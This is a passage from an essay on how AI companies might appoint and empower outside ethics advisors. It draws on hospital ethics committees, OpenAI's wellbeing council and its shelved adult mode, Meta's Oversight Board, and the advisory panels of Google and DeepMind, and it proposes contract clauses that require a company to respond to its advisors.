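A physician who follows these steps is immune from civil and criminal liability and from professional discipline. A judge can extend the 25 days only if the judge finds it reasonable to expect that a willing physician or hospital will come forward. The statute gives the judge no role in deciding whether the committee was right.

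Some of these protections date from 2023, when House Bill 3162 amended the Act. Before then, families received 48 hours' notice of the meeting and had 10 days to find another hospital. Hospitals can no longer use the procedure to overrule patients who are competent and able to communicate. Committees may not base their decision on a judgment about the patient's quality of life, although they may still consider other grounds, such as finding that treatment would prolong the process of dying. Hospitals must also report their use of the procedure to the state, but they still control the committees.

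The leading case began under the older rules, at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth. Tinslee Lewis was born in February 2019 with a severe heart defect and lung disease. Her doctors came to believe that treatment was causing her pain and could not make her better. On October 30, 2019, the hospital's ethics committee agreed, and the ten-day period began. Her mother, Trinity Lewis, sued. In January 2020 a trial judge declined to stop the hospital from withdrawing treatment, but that July the state appeals court in Fort Worth reversed the judge's decision (*T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*).

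The appeals court reasoned that overriding a parent's decision about a child's life is normally a power of the state. A private hospital that exercised this power under a statute therefore probably owed the mother due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires of governments. The Texas and US supreme courts declined to hear the hospital's appeal. Because the ruling concerned a temporary order, it did not settle whether the Act is constitutional. Tinslee went home in April 2022, almost two and a half years after the committee's decision. Her survival doesn't show that the committee was wrong about her suffering, but without a court order, the committee's judgment would have been final.

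Thaddeus Pope, a law professor who studies end-of-life disputes, makes the central objection to the Act in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* (2017), which is that a hospital's own committee judges the hospital's dispute. Most members work for the hospital or alongside its doctors. Excluding the attending physician still leaves colleagues who will keep working with that physician and may never see the family again. This can bias the result even if everyone acts in good faith. Pope accepts that someone other than the family may sometimes have to decide. He has proposed committees shared among several hospitals, and he has pointed to Ontario, where an independent tribunal called the Consent and Capacity Board can hear such disputes.

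The physician Robert Fine and the law professor Thomas Mayo, who helped to draft the Act, defended it in *Resolution of Futility by Due Process* (2003), drawing on two years' experience at a large teaching hospital. Before the Act, Texas families in these disputes had no guaranteed procedure. The Act gives them notice, a meeting, written reasons and time to look for another hospital. The usual alternative is a lawsuit, and the American Medical Association's council also thought that a fair process within medicine would be faster, cheaper and better informed than a court. Defenders also see the transfer requirement as an outside check, because another hospital can take the patient if the committee's view is eccentric.

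That last argument is weaker than it looks, since a hospital may refuse a transfer because it has no bed or the patient has poor insurance. Giving notice and written reasons makes a decision less secret, but not less biased. Pope's argument is stronger, at least where a decision cannot be undone, because the more final a group's decision is, the more independent the group must be of the party it is judging.

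An AI company could recreate the Texas arrangement by accident. Suppose it sets up an ethics panel of its own staff and friendly academics, treats the panel's approval as clearance to put a model back into service, and cites that approval in court when the model hurts someone. The panel then has the power to excuse the company, which benefits the company but not its users. A company that wants to give advisors binding authority should give them the power to stop an action, and should remain liable for anything it does with their permission.

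### OpenAI's wellbeing council

OpenAI chose the lowest level of authority for its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Within about three months, the council's members opposed a product the company had already announced.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). His parents sued OpenAI that August. On September 2, OpenAI disclosed in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun convening a council of experts "earlier this year". Nine days later, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. OpenAI introduced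 the council's members on October 14. The regulator's inquiry came too late to have prompted the idea of a council, though it may have hurried the launch. It is harder to tell whether Adam's death prompted the idea, since "earlier this year" could mean before or after April.

The eight members were researchers and clinicians in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. David Mohr of Northwestern University studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety, and Robert Ross is a former pediatrician who ran a large health foundation. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* reports the technology site Ars Technica's criticism that the company had included no specialist in suicide prevention, even though a suicide had caused much of the concern. OpenAI could also consult its Global Physician Network, which included psychiatrists among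 more than 250 doctors, some of whom helped test and shape ChatGPT's responses. But a suicide specialist would have been most useful on the council, which was to advise on the company's broader approach. By June 2026 the company's web page about the council listed only six members and gave no reason for the change.

The council's terms resembled those of hospital ethics consultation. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) described the council's role as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. In it, the company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Neither announcement committed OpenAI to respond to a recommendation or to pause anything while the council considered it.

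The council seems to have had some influence on the design of safety features. OpenAI reports that it consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to alert parents whose child appeared to be in distress, and that their feedback shaped the tone of those alerts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes working with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact who may be notified when the adult needs support. These accounts all come from OpenAI. They also concern features it wanted to build anyway, which made them an easier test of the council's influence than adult mode.

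On the day OpenAI presented the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He had not warned his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Altman told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The company planned to release the feature that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

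In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode, and all the members reportedly opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI had told them it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. The members could comment on the plan, but nothing in the reporting suggests their comments could have changed the decision to launch.

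### What stopped adult mode

OpenAI did not release adult mode in the first quarter, but the order of events suggests that the council was not the reason. The company kept working on the feature for about two months after the January meeting. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reports that when OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, it cited higher-priority work and still wanted to release the feature eventually. The Decoder adds that internal concerns and technical challenges played a part. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

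Another pressure came from the software OpenAI planned to use to predict users' ages, which at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. Around 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so if that rate held across all of them, some 12 million could have passed as adults. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10 percent. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

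Engineers also had trouble with the model, which had earlier been trained to avoid sexual content. When they retrained it on data that included such content, it also produced illegal scenarios, including incest, that they found hard to filter out. Some employees questioned what the project had to do with the company's mission. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and had just told investors that the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

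Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, which relies on the same report, says investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly decisive. The Financial Times's sources are anonymous and may have had reasons to stress one cause over another. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* notes that OpenAI officially gave a different reason, a refocus on other products, which it had also cited for closing its video generator, Sora, that same week.

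The council's advice might still have mattered. The company could test its warning about minors, and the error rates supported it. An employee who argued against the launch in February could cite both the experts and the test results, and nobody outside can now separate their effects. No such test supported the warning about emotional dependence. But when OpenAI shelved the feature, it said it wanted long-term research on "the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding, which is very close to what the council had said in January.

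The other way was publicity. The Journal revealed the council's opposition after the early March postponement but before the shelving, so the story cannot have caused the postponement but may have contributed to the shelving. If it did, the advice had force because it was leaked, and no company should want its advisors to learn that leaking works.

The council probably contributed to the outcome without determining it. OpenAI would probably have shelved the feature even without the council, because of the investors, the faulty age checks and the training problems. If those had been absent, it would probably have launched over its advisors' unanimous objection.

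OpenAI has not ruled out adult mode. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reported in March that the company had no date for the feature's possible return. In August OpenAI began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and enrolling young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). In September adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had announced no launch by early December.

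With a duty to respond, OpenAI would still have made the decision in January, but someone there would have had to write down what share of minors the company was prepared to let through and what it would do for users who became dependent. An executive who had to state in a letter that the company would proceed despite letting through 12 percent of minors might postpone the launch before investors complained.

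### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives its Oversight Board two levels of authority. The Board, which began work in 2020, reviews selected disputes over whether Meta should have removed or kept a piece of content. It describes itself as 20 experts whose decisions on individual content bind the company (Oversight Board, 2026). The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. Meta may reject these recommendations but must respond to them. The company funds the Board through a trust with its own trustees (Oversight Board, *How We Are Governed*), so that it does not directly pay the people who judge it.

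Meta and its Oversight Board count compliance differently. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company publicly answers every recommendation and has committed to implement, or explore the feasibility of implementing, 80 percent of the 326 it had answered by the end of 2025. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counted 317 recommendations since 2021 and classed 74 percent as implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already does. Both percentages overstate the Board's influence, because the first includes recommendations that Meta has only agreed to explore, which a company can do for years, and the second includes recommendations that changed nothing because Meta was already following them.

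An appendix in which Meta lists recommendations by current status is a more useful record. The table totals the appendix's entries for the second half of 2025.

| Status | Transparency | Policy | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| In progress | 2 | 34 | 13 | 49 |
| Long term | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| No further updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 16 | 43 | 30 | 89 |

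Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations on this list but only 6 of the 43 about policy, which may be newer. The list covers about a quarter of the recommendations Meta has answered, so it doesn't give an overall completion rate. Still, anyone can look up what the company promised and whether it has finished. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its council.

At the Board's urging, Meta now gives users more specific notices when it removes content because a government has reported it as illegal. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the share of affected users who received a notice rose over one year by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

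The Board's weakness showed in early 2025, when Meta overhauled its fact-checking and moderation policies without the Board's input, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. Those changes affected far more people than any ruling on a single post. A duty to respond covers only the questions that reach the advisors, and Meta had not asked the Board about these changes. The Board has admitted to frustrations in its work, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported when the Board marked its first five years.

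Several Board members now offer their experience to AI companies. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Suzanne Nossel, 2026) draws on her experience as a member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A company that grants binding authority similarly gives up a choice in advance because it expects to choose badly under pressure. Meta bound itself only on individual posts and kept the power to rewrite its policies whenever it liked.

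Other Board members argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* (Tech Policy Press) that AI companies should copy the Board's practice of ruling on specific cases and publishing the reasons and the company's responses. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Directors appointed by the trust now form a majority of Anthropic's board, so the trust formally has much more power than the Oversight Board. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep some power to override it. The trust also chooses directors, who run the whole company, rather than ruling on particular incidents.

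These writers have an interest in the model they recommend. AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that the Oversight Board wants to work with other companies and that some AI developers have privately said they would be open to it, but that Meta has so far declined to allow it. On October 1, 2026, the Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

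Meta's division of powers would also suit an AI developer less well than a social media company. A social network makes millions of decisions about posts, and a board can reverse one without much harm to the business. Some decisions at an AI company are similar, such as whether to restore a banned user's account. But after a serious incident, the most important decisions are whether to put a model back into service and whom to warn, and these look more like the policy decisions that Meta kept for itself.

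### Wording for a duty to respond

At a minimum, most AI companies should accept a duty to respond to their outside advisors. Binding authority is worth adding only over whether a model that has contributed to a death or broken into someone's system may return to service, and only if the deciders' pay doesn't depend on the company and they can't be dismissed for their decision. A company that isn't ready to grant binding authority can still agree not to act until it has replied to its advisors.

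The clauses below could go into the terms of reference. The time limits are starting points.

1. The advisors number their recommendations and send them to a named executive who had no part in the conduct under review.
2. Within 14 days, the company answers each recommendation in writing as accepted, accepted in part or rejected. The advisors may shorten this to 48 hours if they believe that delay would put people at risk.
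3. If the company accepts a recommendation, it states what it will do, who is responsible and when they will finish. A promise to explore or consider a recommendation counts as a rejection, unless the company sets a date within 60 days for its final answer.
4. If the company rejects a recommendation, it gives its reasons and the facts it relied on, and states what it will do instead about the problem. If it withholds a reason on legal grounds, it tells the advisors so.
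5. Until it has given its final answer, the company does not launch, restart or expand the product or test that the recommendation concerns. It may always act sooner to protect people.
6. The advisors may reply within seven days. The board committee responsible for safety receives the recommendations, the answers and the reply.
7. If the company misses a deadline, the pause in clause 5 continues until the board committee has met the advisors.
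8. After six months, the company reports its progress to the advisors. It describes a recommendation as complete only when the change is in effect.

Clause 3 would keep a company from reaching Meta's 80 percent by exploring things. OpenAI's council lacked Clause 5 in January 2026. Companies will resist that clause most, because under it a late answer would delay a launch.

In the chatbot example, a reply that the company "takes user wellbeing seriously and will consider the recommendation carefully" would fail clauses 2 and 4. An acceptable rejection might read: "We reject this recommendation. Our staff would have to read about 40,000 private conversations to find these users. We think that intrusion is worse than the risk that some people will miss a general notice. We will send the notice by Friday, keep it at the top of the app for two weeks, and pay for a helpline staffed by clinicians."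 The advisor may still think this is wrong, but can now ask how the company estimated the 40,000, and whether someone who believes the chatbot's delusions is likely to trust a notice telling them not to.

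## Choosing and paying advisors who can disagree

A duty to respond achieves little if the advisors have no useful objections or keep quiet about the ones they have. A company therefore has to ask whether each candidate knows enough to help and could tell the company it is wrong without suffering for it.

### Moral expertise

A domain advisor's competence is fairly easy to check. A psychiatrist has a licence, colleagues who know her work and a record of treating patients. Some of her predictions can also be tested. If she expects few users with early psychosis to open a warning notice, the company can count how many do. But if an ethicist concludes that the company owes each of those users a personal message, no later event will prove the ethicist right or wrong.

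Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be an expert in what people ought to do. Peter Singer argued in his 1972 essay *Moral Experts* that some people can. He reasoned that someone who can spot a bad argument, understands moral concepts and has time to gather the facts should reach sound conclusions more often than someone with none of these advantages. Sceptics reply that well-trained ethicists still reach opposite conclusions about euthanasia, and that an outsider cannot tell which of them is the expert.

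A 2012 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman supports the sceptics. They asked professional philosophers and other people to judge the same moral scenarios in different orders. The order should not matter, but it affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. The scenarios were brief and invented, and an ethicist who spends a week on a real case may do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to defer to an ethicist's first reaction.

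Hospital consultants have moved between these positions. According to *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, many feared imposing their own beliefs on patients and doctors, so they preferred less controversial tasks such as mediation and analysis. ASBH endorses a middle course called ethics facilitation, in which the consultant helps everyone understand one another and tries to bring them to agreement. But agreement alone does not make an outcome defensible, as Tarzian and Wocial (2015) point out in *A Code of Ethics for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*. If the doctors and both children in the stroke case agreed on a plan that the mother's written instructions ruled out, the consultant should object.

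Few consultants now mediate without also making a recommendation. Fox and colleagues found that services made no specific recommendation in 4.1 percent of cases, down from 13 percent in 2000. *The Notion of Neutrality* defends recommendations as long as consultants offer them as advice to help people find the best-justified course, not as moral truths that only the consultant can see.

An AI company can hire moral advisors without settling the philosophical dispute. It can choose them for skills that both sides accept, such as noticing who else a decision affects, finding an option that managers missed, and explaining where a reasonable person might disagree. It should then weigh the advice by the reasons given for it, because, as Tarzian and Wocial warn, a title that includes the word "ethics" can itself convey authority.

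These skills are easy to test. The company could give each candidate two pages about an invented incident and an hour to respond. A good candidate will ask about people the document leaves out, such as the relatives of users who believed the chatbot. It also helps to appoint two moral advisors who reason differently, perhaps a secular philosopher and a religious scholar. If both oppose the same plan, the company can't easily dismiss their objection as the view of one school of thought.

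### Training and certification

Few people who do ethics consultations in US hospitals are professional ethicists. The table shows the average make-up of active services in the survey by Fox and colleagues, alongside the figures for 2000.

| Profession | Share of people doing consultations, 2017–18 | Share in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 24.0% | 34% |
| Nurses | 23.0% | 31% |
| Social workers | 10.9% | 11% |
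| Chaplains | 9.6% | 10% |
| Administrators | 9.3% | 9% |
| Other health care providers | 8.9% | Under 4% |
| Lay people | 4.1% | Under 4% |
| Lawyers | 3.4% | Under 4% |
| Others | 4.0% | Under 4% |

In the later survey, philosophers made up 2.8 percent and ethicists or bioethicists 2.0 percent. Administrators outnumbered the two groups combined by almost two to one. Only 8 percent of the people doing consultations had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, not significantly more than the 5 percent found in 2000. Another 40.3 percent had learned under an experienced colleague's direct supervision, and 41.3 percent had learned without formal supervision. About 61 percent of hospitals do not routinely assess their consultants' competence.

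This mix has some advantages. An experienced nurse knows how families behave under strain, which a philosophy degree doesn't teach. But a bad ethics consultation can affect whether a patient lives, so people learning to do consultations should be supervised, as people learning surgery are.

ASBH opposed turning ethics consultation into a profession when it published its first list of competencies in 1998. By 2011 it had reversed its position and endorsed professional standards, as *In the Literature* (2016) recounts. Its later certification program requires a bachelor's degree, 400 hours of recent experience and a passing score on a multiple-choice exam. A certified consultant should therefore know the accepted rules on, for example, who may decide for an unconscious patient, but the exam can't show whether the consultant can calm a furious son or contradict a senior surgeon.

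Certification does not seem to affect pay. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* surveyed 133 respondents, 28.6 percent of whom were certified, and found that certification did not predict pay after accounting for experience and medical degrees. The respondents came mostly from an email list for clinical ethicists, so they were probably better qualified than the typical consultant.

A certificate in healthcare ethics consultation gives an AI company mild evidence that a candidate has advised on real cases. It doesn't cover chatbots or software, and many good moral advisors won't have it. The company would learn more by asking the candidate for two anonymised examples of past advice and talking to someone who rejected the candidate's recommendation.

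### What the ASBH code asks of consultants

Most hospital ethics consultants work for the hospital they advise, or hold an appointment from it. ASBH's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (2014) says that such people "may be reluctant to disagree with someone of authority and influence". It calls this a conflict of interest, meaning that a personal, professional or financial interest affects the consultant's judgment or may appear to. The code also describes conflicts of obligation, such as when the director of an intensive care unit is also an ethics consultant and may feel pressure to shorten patients' stays.

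ASBH gives consultants three main strategies for handling a conflict of interest. They can avoid the conflict, for instance by having the service assign the case to someone else; they can withdraw from a case they have already taken; or they can disclose the conflict and carry on. They should also negotiate terms of service that minimize conflicts, and be open about who pays them and who they report to. *Conflicts of interest in clinical ethics consults* (2020) lists further options, including a second opinion and a consultation from outside the institution.

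*Clinical Ethics Consulting and Conflict of Interest* (Meyers, 2007) argues that clinical ethics consultants cannot avoid a conflict of interest, but Tarzian and Wocial answer that a hospital salary doesn't by itself create one. They imagine a patient on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The machine is not achieving its purpose, but the patient's surrogate wants to continue. The hospital receives a fixed payment for the patient's care, so stopping would save it money, and it would also free the bed. A consultant who recommends stopping may still be right. Tarzian and Wocial would worry more if the consultant had not involved the family or justified the advice, because a wish to please managers would then be a more plausible reason for the recommendation.

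Tarzian and Wocial's test catches careless bias, but a consultant who leans towards the hospital can meet with the family, write a well-argued note and still recommend what managers want. They also expect consultants to monitor themselves, but people are poor at noticing their own loyalties. And the code was not enforceable when ASBH adopted it, so a consultant under pressure could quote it to a manager but not make the manager comply.

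### Evidence of pressure on consultants

The best direct evidence comes from a small Canadian study. In *A Pilot Qualitative Study of "Conflicts of Interests and/or Conflicting Interests"*, Frolic and Chidwick (2010) interviewed 13 clinical bioethicists about conflicts in their work. They merged the accounts into five composite cases so nobody could identify the speakers. More than half of the 13 said these experiences had led them to change employers or leave the field, according to *How Legal Theory Could Save the Life of Health Care Ethics*, a later analysis of ethicists' conflicts of interest.

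The bioethicists worried about job security, reputation, relationships with colleagues and divided duties, and none of the incidents was a typical conflict over money. A well-drafted fee may therefore not be enough to make a company's advisors independent. The study can't show how common such pressure is, since people with a bad experience may have been more willing to talk, and the interviewers let each person decide what counted as a conflict. Other research, such as *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* (2007), examines whether nurses and social workers fear punishment for calling a consultant, not what happens to the consultant.

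An ethicist might stay quiet out of fear, out of loyalty or because the evidence is unclear, and an observer usually can't tell which. In Toronto in the 1990s, Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children, wanted to warn patients in a drug trial about a risk she believed she had found. The manufacturer, Apotex, threatened to sue her. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis later criticised her own profession for failing to speak out, and the hospital's ethicist replied. *How Legal Theory Could Save the Life of Health Care Ethics* suggests that an ethicist in that position may fear dismissal or a lost pay rise, and finds signs of loyalty to the hospital in the ethicist's reply. It also notes that Olivieri may not have had reliable data from the wider trial.

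Some ethicists may not object because they don't see a problem. In *Why Clinical Ethicists Are Not Activists*, Elliott (2021) says clinical ethicists have few job protections and work in organisations that discourage dissent, but he also argues that insiders often become blind to injustices that outsiders notice. Better job protection would therefore help only those ethicists who notice a problem but are afraid to object.

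### Remedies that hospitals have tried

Sharing an ethics service among hospitals could loosen its ties to each of them. In 26 percent of US hospitals, the service also consults for at least one other hospital. But hospitals that share a service may also have the same owner, so this figure doesn't show how many consultants are independent. Pope's proposal for committees shared among several hospitals goes further because no single hospital would control a committee's membership.

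Adding outside members is simpler. US institutional review boards must include at least one person with no other connection to the institution. Lay people make up only 4.1 percent of those who do ethics consultations. A lone outsider can ask basic questions that everyone else has stopped asking, but may defer to a group of doctors. When a consultant can't withdraw because nobody else nearby is qualified, Tarzian and Wocial suggest that the consultant do the consultation and ask colleagues elsewhere to review it. About a third of hospitals belong to a bioethics network, where a consultant might find such colleagues.

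A tenured university post can protect an ethicist whose hospital dislikes their advice. But many hospital ethicists have only adjunct appointments, which are much easier to end. According to *How Legal Theory Could Save the Life of Health Care Ethics*, it isn't clear whether staff of university-affiliated hospitals can claim academic freedom.

According to the same work, outside ethicists may be no freer. It cites the fear that drug companies shop around among commercial research ethics boards, which earn fees by reviewing studies. A board known for strictness could lose customers, even if no customer ever asks for a particular answer. Similarly, an independent ethicist who persuades one AI company to delay a product may not be hired by its competitors.

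### Google's external council of 2019

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider difficult questions about its use of AI, including facial recognition. The company chose the members, who included academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year, starting in April. Google promised to publish a summary of their discussions but did not commit to following their advice.

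More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, citing her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to the drone executive because of the military uses of AI. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, gave up his seat. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had ever met.

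James's critics argued that a company shouldn't seek ethical advice from someone who opposed legal protections for people its products might harm. Her defenders thought a council without conservatives would ignore the views of much of the public. A company that wants advisors who disagree with it, and with one another, will have to choose some people its staff dislike.

Google made the disagreement harder to handle by announcing the full list before its employees could object. It could have published the selection criteria first, then invited comments on a shortlist for two weeks. Some employees would still have opposed James, but Google would have had to decide whether it would defend her before asking seven other people to join the council. Google also removed members nobody had objected to when it ended the whole council.

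### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, gave a review panel much better terms. In 2016 it set up a division, DeepMind Health, to work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and appointed nine unpaid reviewers. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in the panel's first report that he had not known any of them beforehand. He wanted people with a reputation for integrity who would "yell at us".

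The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) describes its terms in that report:

- The reviewers set their own agenda and had "almost unfettered access" to the company's work.
- They signed no non-disclosure agreement and could talk to the press whenever they liked.
- They controlled a budget of £50,000 a year, with which they ran a secretariat and hired experts without the company's approval.
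- Their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

The panel's hardest early question concerned Streams, an app that alerts doctors to sudden kidney damage. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to develop it. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the arrangement had broken the law. The panel published its first report two days later, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'*. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* reports that the panel agreed the original deal was unclear but found no evidence that DeepMind had breached its contracts, and placed ultimate responsibility for any legal breach on the NHS.

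That conclusion suited the company that had appointed the panel, but that doesn't prove bias. The regulator had also found against the Royal Free, which was legally responsible for the records, and the reviewers had paid for an opinion from a lawyer they chose themselves. A greater weakness was that the panel had not discussed with DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free had changed over time, as one reviewer told a journalist who asked about them (Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*).

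The second report, in June 2018, went further into matters that threatened the company's commercial interests. The reviewers told DeepMind to clarify how it intended to make money (BloombergQuint, *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, 2018). They also questioned its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its potential to become a monopoly (Lovett, *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*). The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) drew up 12 principles, including ones on privacy, reasonable profit and the freedom of staff to raise concerns. DeepMind Health agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year.

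The panel never carried out the next annual assessment. In November 2018, five months after the panel had asked how close DeepMind Health was to Google, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to a new health division at Google. It said a panel designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global business. The panel's budget and access came from DeepMind Health and ended with it, so the panel closed without anyone having to dismiss a reviewer or censor a report.

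### Terms of appointment

An AI company can't remove every pressure on its advisors, but it can decide which ones they will face. Six choices matter most.

If the company picks its advisors, anyone who wants the work has a reason to seem agreeable. Choosing strangers, as Suleyman did, avoids relying on friends but doesn't remove that incentive. Before any incident happens, a company could instead ask a professional association, a university ethics centre and a group representing users to nominate a pool of about ten people. When an incident happens, an administrator outside the company would assign the next suitable person from the pool, and the company could object only to a specific conflict of interest or a missing skill. Advisors would then have little reason to please the company to get work, though they may share their nominator's outlook, and the university may want to please the company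 if it hopes for a donation.

Unpaid advisors have no fee to lose by disagreeing, but they may still value the prestige and the access. Unpaid work also favours people who are wealthy or have an understanding employer. Julian Huppert, who chaired the DeepMind panel, told Quartz that working unpaid had become "unsustainable" for some of the reviewers. DeepMind agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. Using a public pay scale was sensible because neither side could treat the amount as a reward.

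*It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* reports that 24.1 percent of hospital ethics consultants worked unpaid, and that the seven who charged by the hour averaged about $171. At that rate, an outside advisor would cost about $13,700 for ten eight-hour days. The company should fix the fee in advance and pay it into an independent account before the work starts, so that it can't withhold money after bad news. The advisor may still want to please the company in the hope of another assignment.

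Neither advisors nor their partners should hold shares or options in the company. Suppose an advisor whose fee is less than $15,000 owns $300,000 of the company's shares. If her recommendation to pause a product lowers the share price by 5 percent, she loses $15,000, which is more than she was paid for the advice.

Grants are harder to deal with because AI companies support so much academic research, both with money and with free use of their models. A professor whose doctoral students depend on that access has almost as much to lose as an employee. Banning grants during the appointment and for a year afterwards removes the immediate pressure, but not the hope of a grant later. A ban also excludes some of the people who know the technology best. A company might accept a domain advisor who discloses a past grant, since other specialists can check the technical advice. The company should be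 stricter with moral advisors, because their advice is harder to check.

An advisor who wants another term has a reason to avoid displeasing the company towards the end of the current one. A single three-year term, with no renewal, removes that reason. Longer terms let advisors learn how the company works but also give them time to become fond of the people they are judging. The DeepMind reviewers set their own term limit, and Huppert stepped down as chair after two years. For an advisor engaged on one incident, the appointment should last until the company reports what it did with the recommendations. Advisors on fixed terms may still seek a job at the company afterwards, so the agreement should rule that out for two years.

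If the company can dismiss an advisor at will, the advisor has a reason not to disagree with it. The agreement should allow removal only for a hidden conflict of interest, a serious breach of confidentiality or a failure to do the work, and someone outside the company should decide whether one of these grounds applies. This would protect individual advisors, but Google and DeepMind ended entire panels. A company should therefore also agree that if it closes or reorganises the panel, it will pay the members for the rest of their terms, let them finish their current work and give them three months to publish a final report. These terms would not prevent the company from keeping the panel but no longer consulting it on anything important.

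An advisor with a secure job elsewhere can afford to lose this work. As a rule of thumb, no advisor should earn more than a tenth of their income from the company. But the other employer may have its own interests; a university, for example, may want a research partnership with the company. An advisor who also works for a competitor may have a motive to be harsh, and one who advises the whole industry may worry about becoming known as difficult. The company should ask each advisor for a list of all clients and major funders from the past three years, and publish it with the appointment.

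These terms slow a company down somewhat and take away some of its control. A small developer may not manage all of them. If it can manage only two, it should fix the fee in advance and limit the grounds for removal, because these protect the advisor when a disagreement arises.

### Outside advisors and in-house ethicists

An AI company can also employ ethicists. They hear about a plan while engineers are still discussing it, know whom to ask for data, and can check months later whether a promised change happened. An outsider usually arrives after the incident and spends the first few days learning how the product works. But an employee's salary, shares and promotion depend on the company, and the employee may come to share its assumptions, as Elliott fears for hospital ethicists.

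An in-house post can also become vacant quickly. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026 after less than a year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Hers was one of several prominent departures within a few weeks. We can't infer from the timing why she left or that anyone pressured her.

Any such departure, though, may leave the company's outside advisors without the person who sent them documents and chased late replies. The company should name a deputy for that role and keep the records where the deputy can find them. It should also offer any departing ethicist a meeting with the board committee responsible for safety, with no managers present, so that the committee learns of any disagreement.

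A company with enough money should use both an in-house ethicist and an outside advisor. In the chatbot case, the in-house ethicist could notice that nobody has asked what the company owes its users, assemble the facts and follow up on the answer. The outside advisor should judge whether to contact those users, because the in-house ethicist may have approved the update that harmed them. For the same reason, the in-house ethicist should not choose the outside advisor.

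## Giving advisors access to records and to the people harmed

Outside advisors usually learn about an incident from the company that hired them. Its staff write the briefing, choose the documents and decide which colleagues may talk to the advisors. An advisor with a fixed fee and a secure appointment is free to disagree with the company, but has little basis for doing so if every fact came from the company. Hospital ethics consultants have a milder version of this problem, because they hear more from a patient's doctors and nurses than from the patient or family.

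### Whose account hospital consultants hear

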